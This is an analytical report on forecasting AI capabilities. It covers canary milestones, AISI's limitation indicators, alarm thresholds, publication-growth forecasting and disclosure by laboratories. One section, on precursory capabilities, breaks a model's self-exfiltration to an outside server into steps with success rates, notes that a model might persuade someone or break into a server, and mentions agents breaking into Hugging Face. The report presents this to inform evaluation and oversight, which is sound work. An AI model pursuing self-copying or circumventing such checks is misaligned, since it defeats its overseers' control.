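Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. A canary is a milestone on which many later capabilities depend. To find one, organisers first choose an event they want warning of and ask experts what currently prevents it. They should ask each expert only about their own field. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. Organisers then treat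 overcoming each limit as a milestone.

Next, the experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means, at minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows and for bottlenecks, which are milestones that AI must pass to reach an important later one.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated this with high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the key cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts from several disciplines about what was holding machine learning back. Their answers gave 34 milestones, including grammar, common sense, causal reasoning and even conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without a panel, and called the map "far from definitive". They picked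 three canaries:

- **Representations that a model can take apart and recombine.** A model with this ability could learn the pattern "X gives Y to Z" once and apply it to any X, Y and Z. Arrows lead to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory**, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it in a new setting and update it.
- **Positing unobservables**, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as a quantity or another person's intention. An arrow leads to causal reasoning.

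Models have since passed several of the later milestones. They write grammatical prose, answer questions about images and solve research-level mathematics problems. But nobody had defined a test for the first canary, so nobody can say whether or when models passed it. The canary gave no warning of the later advances. Models may have passed it unnoticed, or they may not have needed it for grammar and mathematics.

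Flexible memory is easier to assess, because Cremer and Whittlestone explained each of its arrows:

| Later milestone | Why it should need flexible memory | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | To compare situations, a model has to retrieve earlier ones | Strong on puzzles |
| Acting in unpredictable environments with delayed rewards | Planning needs a record of past actions and results | Strong in games, uneven in real work |
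| Continual learning, and learning from changing data | New data has to update what the model has stored | Still weak after release |
| Reinterpreting old data | A model has to retrieve stored information and change it | No agreed test |

The evidence for these arrows is mixed. When OpenAI's o1 and o3 were new, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described models approaching elite skill at programming with "no obvious progress on long-term memory". Continual learning has also lagged, as the map implied. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory software, which suggests that memory helps in unfamiliar environments. Analogical reasoning fits the map less well. Sarma and colleagues record a score of roughly 85% in February 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of novel abstract reasoning, although they are unsure how much of it reflects better reasoning rather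 than methods suited to that test.

The map has not yet produced a clear warning, but this is weak evidence against the method, because two people drew the map as an illustration and said that only a proper trial could show how accurate the method was. They also expected narrower questions to work better. Their other illustration concerns AI that manipulates voters. Its possible milestones include sentiment analysis, the ability to recognise the feelings expressed in a text, which researchers can test directly.

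Even a correct map might give little warning. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that progress could be very rapid once AI passed a canary, and suggested adding estimated time intervals to the map's arrows. They also worried that a good map would show developers what to work on next.

### Eight indicators from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more practical approach. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, identified eight indicators of progress against the limitations that AI systems had in September 2025. They used a literature review, interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, and an internal workshop. The event they had in mind was AI that could automate most cognitive labour. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), a summary of the work, sets out the limitations under six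 headings and suggests evidence to look for under each:

| Limitation | Suggested evidence of progress | Movement by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Wins in competitions with human judges, such as essay prizes | Small |
| Tasks that take people a long time | METR's time horizon | Large: from a few hours to at least 16 |
| Complex environments | Field tests, such as running a small business | Mixed |
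| Reliability | Tests of false statements and of long chains of reasoning | Unclear |
| Adaptability | Tests of memory; models that adjust themselves to new knowledge | Some within a task, less after release |
| Original insight | AI hypotheses that experiments confirm; papers in leading journals | Large in mathematics, unclear elsewhere |

AISI set no numerical scale, so the last column is a judgement based on scattered results. The best evidence on work that is hard to verify comes from METR's latest judgement tasks, on which models did poorly. AISI's example of failure in complex environments was a vending machine business that Anthropic's Claude ran without turning a profit. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, but Naam's comparison of benchmarks with office work is a reason for caution about both complex environments and reliability.

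AI systems have made the most progress on original insight where software can check the result. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can verify, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Adaptability is harder to judge. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* treats it as an open question. In the slowest of its three trajectories, AI systems in 2030 still struggle to retain skills they learn after deployment, produce novel insights and complete open-ended tasks.

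AISI's list is much easier to use than the canary map because most entries come with something an analyst can observe, but it does not rank the limitations or show how they depend on one another. For example, the length of task a model can complete depends on its reliability at each step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself will finish a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. Because a small gain in reliability can produce a large jump in the length of task a model can do, reliability is a good candidate for a canary.

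The choice of experts also limits the list. AISI mostly interviewed people who believe that scaling up current language models will be enough to automate most cognitive labour. Researchers who think a new kind of system is needed might have named other barriers.

### Breaking a dangerous capability into components

*Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, applies similar reasoning to dangerous capabilities. It defines precursory capabilities, or "but for" skills, as the smaller components a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. Evaluators arrange them in zones, from basic skills to the "red line" that a developer has promised not to cross without stronger safeguards. Apollo Research wants developers to tell government institutes about each precursor as soon as they find it, and to add precursors to their safety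 policies as earlier tripwires.

Suppose the red line is a model copying itself to an outside server and continuing to run there. To do this, it must complete three steps. In tests, it obtains its own files 90% of the time, pays for a server 5% of the time and installs itself 80% of the time. Its chance of completing all three can't exceed 5%, the chance for the hardest step. Evaluators should watch payment most closely, because a rise from 5% to 60% would remove the main obstacle. Testing only the whole task might show no successes until shortly before the danger became serious.

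This reasoning fails if a model can get around a supposedly necessary step. A model that cannot pay for a server might persuade someone to lend it one, or break into one. Low scores are also poor evidence of inability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but cannot establish an upper limit. A precursor alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

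### Setting the alarm level

After choosing an indicator, a programme has to decide what value should set off the alarm. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for governments. The first is a demonstration that AI systems can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks. The second is the substantial automation of more than 50% of AI research. If either occurred, planners who had assumed that advanced AI was far away would have to reconsider.

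It is hard to say whether the first trigger has been met, although both look concrete. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, reports that the best models can rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust in a week. People would probably need much longer. But the existing program defines exactly what the new one should do, which makes the work easier to check than most projects. The trigger's wording does not specify whether such a project counts, how much human help is allowed, or whether one success is enough.

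A programme also has to say how finished work will be judged. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes a METR study of code changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench. Human maintainers would have rejected about half of them, for reasons such as breaking unrelated code. A trigger based on automated tests alone could go off too early.

Whether the second trigger goes off depends on how people count research. Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of its research time on coding and running experiments, and 40% on choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI does 80% of the coding and experiments and 10% of the rest, it does 52% of the total and the trigger goes off. If the laboratory counts only projects that AI carries from idea to conclusion, the share may be zero. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and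 development, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company may count AI's contribution differently than RAND would. Epoch AI's *Toward an ONET for AI R&D* notes that researchers have had to rely on proxies such as compute because full automation is hard to measure.

There is still a case for setting the alarm near 50%. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1 / (1 − share) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%. Most of the acceleration would therefore come after the alarm. The formula ignores the wait for scarce chips, which could keep the speed-up much lower. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that new data may not settle whether automation will make progress accelerate or level off, because people on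 each side start from different assumptions about how research works.

A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off in setting a lower alarm level. An office wants warning before AI systems can complete, with a 50% success rate, software projects that take a skilled worker two weeks, or about 80 hours. It tracks the time horizon and assumes that the horizon doubles every six months, with a 20% chance before each doubling that progress stops. An alarm is false if the horizon never reaches 80 hours.

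| Alarm level | Doublings still needed | Lead time if progress continues | Chance that the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3 | 18 months | 49% |
| 20 hours | 2 | 12 months | 36% |
| 40 hours | 1 | 6 months | 20% |
| 80 hours | 0 | None | 0% |

The office should choose the highest level that leaves enough time to act. If its preparations take a year, that level is 20 hours, and about one alarm in three will be false. A 40-hour alarm would be false less often, but it would come six months too late. The right level also depends on the speed of progress. If the horizon doubled every three months, the office would need an alarm at five hours to get a year's notice, and the chance of a false alarm would rise to 59%.

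Real measurements are less clear-cut. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was so uncertain that the office could not have told whether the model had passed the 10-, 20- or 40-hour level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, points out that even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead to agents that can do many software tasks lasting days or weeks in under a decade. But an error that size can make an alarm useless, because with a six-month doubling time it equals about 20 months, more than the longest lead time in the table. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) also notes that progress on single tasks is often uneven. A test like Zero Energy, on which scores went from zero to perfect, leaves no room for an intermediate alarm level.

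Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold because they would rather spend slightly too much on monitoring than miss an important change. Sarma and colleagues argue against too much precaution because premature rules can favour large companies over small ones, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research whose loss nobody will notice. The two positions are compatible if the response grows with the evidence, with analysts running more tests at a low threshold and governments restricting a product only at a much higher one.

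Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks, and no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. These are good reasons to avoid automatic bans, but they apply less strongly to automatic reviews. If officials can decide whether a threshold mattered after it has been crossed, they can explain away every warning. A commitment to hold a review within a month, for example, would still leave them free to choose the response.

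### When capabilities arrive in an unexpected order

Canaries and precursory capabilities depend on people being able to work out which capabilities have to come first. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted their panels to include specialists in how mental abilities develop in children and animals. But AI has often gained abilities in a different order. Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes the linguist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 1994 that abilities any four-year-old has, such as recognising a face or walking across a room, were among the hardest engineering problems. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) likewise expressed doubt that the components of human intelligence would map perfectly onto the field of AI. By 2025, models matched human experts in parts of mathematics and coding, but Claude failed to make money from a vending machine.

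This is strong evidence against using child development as a timetable, but the order of AI progress has not been random. AISI said that models were further ahead in mathematics and coding than in work that needs judgement because it is easier to train them on answers that software can check. METR's results a year later fit the same pattern, though the gap was already visible when AISI wrote, so they show only that the pattern lasted. A panel drawing a map today would still do better to ask how developers can train each ability than when a child acquires it.

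Some dependencies are also safer to rely on than others. A model that makes frequent errors and does not correct them cannot reliably finish a long task, whatever order its other abilities develop in. It is much less certain that a model needs human-like flexible memory to work on a project for months, because it might manage by keeping notes in a text file. Evaluators who waited for better memory before testing for such projects could miss the capability, so they also need to test for it directly.

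## What can publications reveal, and how accurate are forecasts made from them?

Researchers often publish an idea before any company trains a large model that uses it, so papers can give earlier notice than most other public sources. Papers are also easy to count, because databases record the titles, dates, authors and references of hundreds of millions of publications. American researchers have spent years trying to predict from these records which topics will grow fastest. Growth can be measured for tens of thousands of topics each year, so researchers can check many of these predictions at once, which is rarely possible in horizon scanning.

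### FUSE and the storm standard

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran the FUSE programme from 2011 to 2017. Until then, specialists had to read a field's literature to judge what was emerging in it, often in a hurry, and others had little chance to check their judgement afterwards. IARPA wanted software that could search papers and patents in every discipline, in English and Chinese, and identify technical terms that showed signs of becoming prominent, with the evidence for each. Analysts would then examine those areas closely. IARPA hypothesised that a technology leaves traces in public papers and patents while it is emerging, and aimed to give two to five years' notice.

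*A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), co-written by FUSE's founding manager, reports that the main difficulty was scoring the software. Researchers on the programme tried comparing its ranking of topics with experts' opinions, and its ranking of terms with how often people later used them. Small numbers were a problem because a term that goes from two papers to eight has quadrupled, so it outranks one that goes from 1,000 to 2,000. The results also depended on where the researchers drew the line between emerging and not emerging, and information from the future leaked into the software's training data.

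The programme also needed a standard that analysts and their superiors would understand. After consulting potential users, the team borrowed one from forecasts of major storms. Three days ahead, forecasters get one warning in three right and miss about half the storms. If 100 storms occur and forecasters issue 150 warnings, 50 of them right, there are 100 false alarms and 50 misses. The Critical Success Index (CSI) is then 50 / (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. Klavans and colleagues adopted 25% as the pass mark for predicting the growth of a research topic three years ahead.

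The CSI suits rare events because it ignores correct predictions that nothing will happen. If 5% of topics take off, someone who never issues a warning is right 95% of the time but has a CSI of zero. One can also calculate it directly from precision and recall:

1 / CSI = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

With a precision of one third and a recall of one half, the right-hand side is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the CSI is again 25%. The formula implies that the CSI is never higher than precision or recall.

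The pass mark is only a convention. A storm forecast that is wrong two times in three is still useful because boarding up windows is cheap, but responding to a research warning may cost more.

### How Klavans and colleagues predict growth

Klavans and colleagues first used an algorithm to sort tens of millions of papers from Scopus, a commercial database, into research clusters based on which papers cite which. They took the idea from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists work in communities of perhaps a hundred people around a shared problem, and that citations are one way to find these communities. The team made two maps of science, one with 91,726 clusters from papers published up to 2012 and one with 104,677 clusters from papers published up to 2018.

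They then defined exceptional growth as an increase of more than 8% a year in a cluster's share of all published papers. The total number of papers grows by about 2% a year, so this corresponds to roughly 10% annual growth in the cluster's own output, a threshold that business analysts have long used to identify fast-growing markets. They measured growth from the year in which the cluster's share was highest, which excludes clusters that are merely recovering from a decline. Suppose a cluster's share peaks at 10 papers per 100,000 in 2012, falls to 8 in 2014 and reaches 11 in 2017. It has grown by 11% a year since 2014 but by only 2% a year since its peak, so it does not qualify.

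The team tested ten possible predictors and kept four:

| Predictor | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Paper vitality | How recent the cluster's papers from the past ten years are | 0.473 |
| Stage | How recently the cluster's share peaked | 0.292 |
| Leading journals | Number of papers in 250 top journals | 0.113 |
| Change in reference vitality | Whether papers have begun to cite newer work than is usual for the cluster | 0.100 |

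Each predictor is expressed in standard deviations from the average cluster, and the score is the weighted sum. In 2014 the highest score in computing went to software-defined networks, a way of controlling network equipment from a central program. In the order of the table, its values were 5.03, 3.47, 3.12 and 0.54, so its score was

0.473 × 5.03 + 0.292 × 3.47 + 0.113 × 3.12 + 0.100 × 0.54 = 3.80

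Its share then grew by 45.9% a year. Paper vitality and stage supplied 3.39 of the 3.80 points, so the method mostly picks topics that are young and have never been more popular.

Flagging every cluster whose share was at its peak would have caught 82% of the fast growers in 2013, with a CSI of 17%. Of the 5,397 clusters of at least 20 papers that were at their peak that year, 967 (18%) went on to exceptional growth, compared with fewer than 1% of those whose peak was three years old. The full method does better, with a CSI of about 27% for all nine fields of science combined in 2014, but a rule that uses one fact about each cluster gets more than half of that score.

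### The 2014 test in computing

The team's Computing Technology field had 3,261 clusters with at least 20 papers in 2014, and 172 of them grew exceptionally over the next three years. Klavans and colleagues issued warnings for the 258 with the highest scores. They report a precision of 42.9% and a recall of 64.5%, which means about 111 correct warnings:

| | Grew exceptionally | Did not | Total |
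|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 111 | 147 | 258 |
| No warning | 61 | 2,942 | 3,003 |
| Total | 172 | 3,089 | 3,261 |

The critical success index (CSI) is 111 hits / (111 hits + 147 false alarms + 61 misses), or about 35%, well above the standard for storm forecasts. Picking 258 clusters at random would have found about 14 of the fast growers, compared with the 111 found here. Eight of the ten highest-scoring forecasts were correct.

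Six of the nine fields met the standard. The method worked worst in a group that includes law, politics and economics, where its precision was 19.7%. It worked especially well in computer vision and language, the part of computing closest to AI, where it issued about 65 warnings and identified 33 of the 43 fast-growing clusters.

### How hindsight helped

A forecaster working in 2014 could not have produced that table, because Klavans and colleagues set the number of warnings at 1.5 times the number of clusters that later grew, which nobody knew at the time. If an office had issued the same 258 warnings in a period when only 86 clusters grew, and had still predicted 64.5% of those clusters, about 55 of its warnings would have been correct, giving a precision of 21% and a CSI of 19%.

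The weights also relied on data that a forecaster in 2014 would not have had. The team calculated them from the growth that followed 2013 and 2014, then used them to score forecasts for 2014. This probably did not inflate the result much, because four weights can hardly overfit some 160,000 observations, and the predictors had the same order of importance in data from other periods. But a real forecaster would have had to use weights from an earlier period, and the weights varied between periods.

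Leakage through the clusters is harder to notice. Suppose a handful of papers introduce an idea in 2014 and hundreds of others cite them by 2018. An algorithm that clusters papers using citations up to 2018 will put the early papers in a cluster of their own, and a backtest will include that cluster among the candidates for 2014. An analyst in 2014 would have found the same papers scattered over older topics, so the clusters already contain part of what the forecast was supposed to predict.

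To avoid this, the team took its 2014 result from the map built on papers up to 2012, and assigned newer papers to clusters mainly by their references. When it repeated the test with the later map, which contains leaked information about 2014, the CSI for computing rose from 35% to about 41%. Leakage may explain the difference, but the later map also used a better clustering algorithm, and the team has not measured the two effects separately. Only the forecasts for 2013 and 2014 were free of leakage and had known outcomes. The older map met the standard in both years, but it had failed for 2010, 2011 and 2012, and the team could not say why.

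With every cluster included, neither map reached 25% in any year, so Klavans and colleagues concentrated on clusters with at least 20 papers in the forecast year. This was reasonable because growth from five papers to seven in three years counts as exceptional but may be chance, and users told them they were not interested in such small topics. But a new idea starts with one paper, so excluding small clusters removes the stage at which a warning would be earliest. By the time a topic has 20 papers a year, specialists in the field have probably heard of it.

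### What happened when CSET used the method

In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (2021), Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues applied the method at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They merged four databases, including a large Chinese one, which gave them broader coverage than Scopus but less complete citation links. In backtests for three periods between 2014 and 2019, the CSI fell to 17%. They expected a lower score because clusters are less distinct when links are missing.

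For AI clusters the average was 19%, but the result ranged from 8% to 43%. The team ran the clustering algorithm nine times for each period, and its random element led it to group the AI papers differently each time. An analyst who happened to use a good run could have been far too confident.

CSET then put a model of this kind into the Map of Science, a public tool from its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) for browsing research clusters. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that the model's precision over time was only about 10%. The CSI can't exceed precision, so it was at most about 10%, far below its value in the backtest.

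How bad this is depends on how common such growth was. In the data for ETO's replacement model, fewer than 9% of clusters grew that fast. If the share was close to 9% among the clusters ETO used to test the old model, that model's warnings were hardly better than random picks. If it was nearer to 4%, as in Klavans and colleagues' 2014 data, the warnings were two or three times better than random picks.

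Several causes are plausible. The pandemic disrupted publishing worldwide, so patterns from before 2020 may not have held afterwards. CSET also changed one predictor. Klavans and colleagues measured whether a cluster's papers had begun to cite newer work, while Rahkovsky and colleagues measured how recently other papers had cited the cluster. They kept the old weight of 0.1, which is so small that the change probably mattered little. Hindsight in the backtests may have mattered more.

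ETO has replaced its four-predictor model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, such as its age, past growth, share of preprints and number of collaborating countries. Boyack and Klavans had also tried adding predictors. The data for *An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research* (2022) cover 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters. ETO reports "huge gains in predictive power" from its network, but the network's warnings are much harder to explain than those of the old model, which let an analyst see which predictor had produced a warning. FUSE, by comparison, had wanted evidence with every nomination.

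Those gains come from a test that is easier than real forecasting. ETO trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, but both groups covered the same forecast years, 2015 to 2022. The network could therefore learn how the pandemic affected research in general and apply that to the test clusters. In a stricter test, ETO would train it only on forecasts whose outcomes were known by 2022, have it predict growth from 2022 to 2025, and count the correct predictions. The clusters also reflect information from after the forecast years, because CSET last drew them in December 2025.

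One training choice could keep precision low. Fast-growing clusters are rare, so ETO repeats them in the training data until they are as common as other clusters. Otherwise, the network could score well by never issuing a warning. But because rapid growth is far more common in this training data than in reality, the network will tend to issue too many warnings unless someone corrects for this. The first real check will take time, because predictions that use data up to the end of 2025 cover 2026 to 2028.

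### Growth in papers and growth in capability

Even a perfect forecast of this kind predicts only how many papers people will write. Klavans and colleagues' ten highest-scoring computing topics for 2014 included communication between nearby phones, mobile malware, event detection on Twitter, wireless charging for electric cars and the internet of things. Eight of the ten grew as predicted. None was about deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), which was already transforming image recognition and would soon transform machine translation and computer Go. Deep learning clusters may have been among the other 248 warnings, but an analyst who read only the top ten would have missed the most important development in AI.

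The team's 2018 list concentrates on AI:

| Topic | Papers in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks | 964 |
| Intelligent fault diagnosis | 142 |
| Convolutional neural networks | 4,238 |
| Semantic image segmentation | 1,038 |
| Deep computational models | 58 |
| Image captioning | 615 |
| Hate speech detection | 105 |
| ReLU networks | 62 |
| Few-shot learning | 53 |
| Word embedding | 1,831 |

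Neither transformers nor language models appear in the list, although the transformer was already a year old. The closest topic is word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers, and its cluster may have contained some early papers on language models. Few-shot learning, in which a system learns a task from a handful of examples, became one of the best-known abilities of large language models two years later, but in 2018 much of the work on it concerned images. The list contains hints that are recognizable in hindsight, but nothing in it indicated to a reader in 2018 that machines would soon write essays and computer programs.

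There are two likely reasons. First, the transformer began as a better method for machine translation, an established topic, and a new method does not form a cluster until enough papers on it cite each other. Second, much of the later progress came from training similar models with far more data and compute. A company can do that and publish very few papers, so the number of publications may barely change while capability grows quickly.

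The number of papers on a topic can also grow for reasons unrelated to capability. Research on detecting hate speech grew when social media companies and governments badly wanted a solution, and a hard problem can attract papers for years without anyone solving it. Whittlestone and Clark therefore wanted governments to read publication counts alongside benchmark scores.

CSET's later list did somewhat better. Rahkovsky and colleagues forecast growth between May 2020 and May 2023, and their five highest-ranked language topics included text completion and neural conversation models. OpenAI released ChatGPT within that period, in November 2022. But the forecast flagged 161 of 600 AI clusters, and the same top five included hate speech detection and word embeddings across languages. An official with the full list would still have had to work out which few of the 161 topics would have large effects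 outside research.

Analysts can instead follow a topic they already consider important. CSET does this with software that classifies each paper as relevant or not, since keyword searches go out of date as researchers change their vocabulary. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports a precision of 88% and a recall of 100% for papers on developing large language models, and somewhat lower scores for cybersecurity and chip design. These figures are much higher than those for predicting growth because classifying existing papers is a much easier task. The method is good for measuring known fields but cannot find new ones. CSET added the language model category in 2024, when the topic's importance was already widely recognised.

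### AI models as forecasters of science

Two sets of tests from 2026 suggest that AI models are good at recognising a plausible next step in research but poor at predicting which step researchers will take, even though the models can read far more papers than an analyst can.

For *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025, using the first year for training and the second for testing. One task, close to horizon scanning, was to predict how much each of 202 topics' share of papers would rise or fall from one year to the next. The best method, based on the prominence of each topic's authors, explained 17% of the variation between topics. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line explained 15%. A method based on recent citations was better at predicting which topics would rise and which would fall, but it was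 so wrong about the size of the changes that it did worse overall than predicting the average change for every topic. The team tried only simple methods on this task, so more elaborate ones might do better.

The team also asked language models to write the title and abstract of a future paper. Each model received the earlier papers that the real one drew on most heavily, and another AI model graded the similarity of the two abstracts from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and a version that could search the older literature averaged 5.86. Copying the abstract of a randomly chosen source paper scored 4.31, which makes these results less impressive. The models also had information that a horizon scanner would not have, because a list of the papers a future study will build on already reveals much of its subject.

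Ajith and colleagues had AI systems generate a year of imaginary papers, one day at a time. These papers were less varied than real research, and they became less novel as the year went on, mostly because they increasingly resembled earlier imaginary ones. A horizon scanner that relied on such a system to suggest what might come next would get many versions of the same few ideas.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test called CUSP. It covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines, and the main results for each model use events from after its training data ends. GPT-5.4, the best of the six models at recognising mechanisms, chose the approach that later worked from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked whether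 an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time. No model did better than 53%, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. All six also tended to predict dates that were too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months.

The yes-or-no result may understate what these models can do. The questions concern very specific findings. One asks whether a method will show that a certain kind of drug strengthens the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without added effects on the heart and breathing. The team altered real findings to create questions with the answer "no", so a model often has to tell a true claim from a slightly changed one. The models did hardly any better on events from before their training data ended, which that data might have covered. This suggests the questions are hard for reasons other than having to predict the future, and broader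 questions might be easier.

The predicted dates are late partly because CUSP includes only events that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of several advances is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2025 to 2030, and sensibly guesses the end of 2027 for each. The test would include only the advances that arrived early, so every guess it scored would look late. LLaMA 3.3, the weakest model at recognising mechanisms, had the best date score because its guesses fell on average in July 2025, close to the middle of the test period, which could result from luck or habit without any insight into science.

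*Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI*, the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the CUSP study, also reports that the timing of advances was more predictable in AI than in biology, chemistry or physics. This may be because AI results depend less on slow experiments and benchmarks measure progress regularly. The models in both studies are older than the best systems of late 2026, which might do better. For now, the evidence supports using AI models to suggest possibilities and sort papers, but not to set probabilities without checking them against past results.

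### Delays and unpublished work

Publication data arrive late. Rahkovsky and colleagues allowed 150 days between a paper's publication and its appearance in their database. Some details take longer, and ETO's *Documentation* for the Map of Science advises caution with any data from the past one to two years. ETO uses papers only up to the end of 2025 for predictions made after an update in July 2026.

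New topics take even longer to get their own cluster. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying dataset, CSET leaves out papers less than 1,000 days old when it draws its clusters, because they have too few citations to give stable results. It then adds each one to the existing cluster it fits best. CSET last drew the clusters in December 2025, so they are based on papers from before about March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Because newer papers can only join clusters defined by older ones, an entirely new topic could go unnoticed for almost three years.

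These delays limit what the method is good for. Klavans and colleagues consider it unsuitable for forecasts of less than two years, because papers take time to appear, or of more than five, because the structure of research changes. They think it works best at three to four years. AI capabilities can change much faster than that, as when FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months. Preprints help, since researchers can post them within days of finishing, but they go into the same clusters and take just as long to be cited.

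Coverage also has gaps. FUSE worked with Chinese papers from the start, and Rahkovsky and colleagues included a Chinese database, but the current Map of Science leaves out papers that appear only in China-based journals. Anyone who uses it to compare American and Chinese research will miss part of the Chinese work.

The largest gap in publication data is unpublished research. ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* describes the field as remarkably open, with scientists sharing results daily, but says parts of this culture may be starting to shift. Nobody has a good measure of how far the shift has gone. ETO says it cannot know how much unpublished research exists or how different its map of research would look with it. Counting each company's papers would not measure the shift either, because a company can publish hundreds of minor studies and keep its most important training methods secret,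 as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

Secrecy would especially damage these forecasts because they depend on growth in publications. If several leading laboratories stopped publishing on a promising method, its share of papers could fall just as the method began to work, and the software would classify the topic as past its peak. A bulk release can have the opposite effect. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 will appear in the databases as a sudden burst of activity, although the model had done the work earlier, when only the company's staff could have followed its progress.

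## How do programmes learn what is happening inside laboratories?

AI companies use new models themselves before they sell them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, ran on models that OpenAI had not released. Until release, outsiders mostly have to guess what a model does, though the company can measure it.

The share of AI research that AI systems do is even harder to see from outside. Sarma and colleagues consider it the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. They think that laboratories are best placed to track it, and that outsiders working from indirect signs would get far less reliable results. Horizon scanners therefore depend on what companies, or people inside them, are willing or obliged to tell. The main channels, from the shallowest to the deepest, are:

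| Channel | Who sees the information | When | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Anyone | Mostly at release | Nearly everything that no law covers |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | The interviewer or an authority | At any time | Whatever staff may not or dare not say |
| Voluntary testing | A testing institute | Usually shortly before release | The model itself |
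| Legal reports | A named government office | At release, at fixed intervals and after incidents | Details outside the legal definitions |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, and the public in part | During development | Evidence that it removes before publication |

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's test results, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. These documents can contain findings that outsiders could not easily obtain, such as OpenAI's evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests more often than its predecessor. But the company chooses most of the tests and decides how to describe the results, and a card published on release day gives no advance notice of the model.

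The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets a low legal minimum for disclosure. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report by the day of release, with basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information removed, give the reason, and keep the full text for five years. A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally.

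### Staff and whistleblowers

People who work with an unreleased model every day know what it does well and where it fails, so interviewing them can provide information much earlier than system cards do. Sarma and colleagues suggest regularly asking AI researchers how much AI helps them in their work. However, the answers are hard to check, confidentiality agreements limit what staff can say, and someone on one team may know little about the rest of the company.

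Staff sometimes speak publicly as a group. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, identifies three claims behind the letter, including that companies are close to fully automating AI research and development (R&D), and notes that the letter doesn't specifically justify any of them. The letter is evidence that many insiders believe full automation is close, but employees who disagreed had no reason to sign, and horizon scanners cannot tell what data the signatories had seen.

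Whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing covered employees who report certain concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who told a government analyst only that a new model could run its own experiments would probably not be protected.

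### Testing before release, and the dispute over British access

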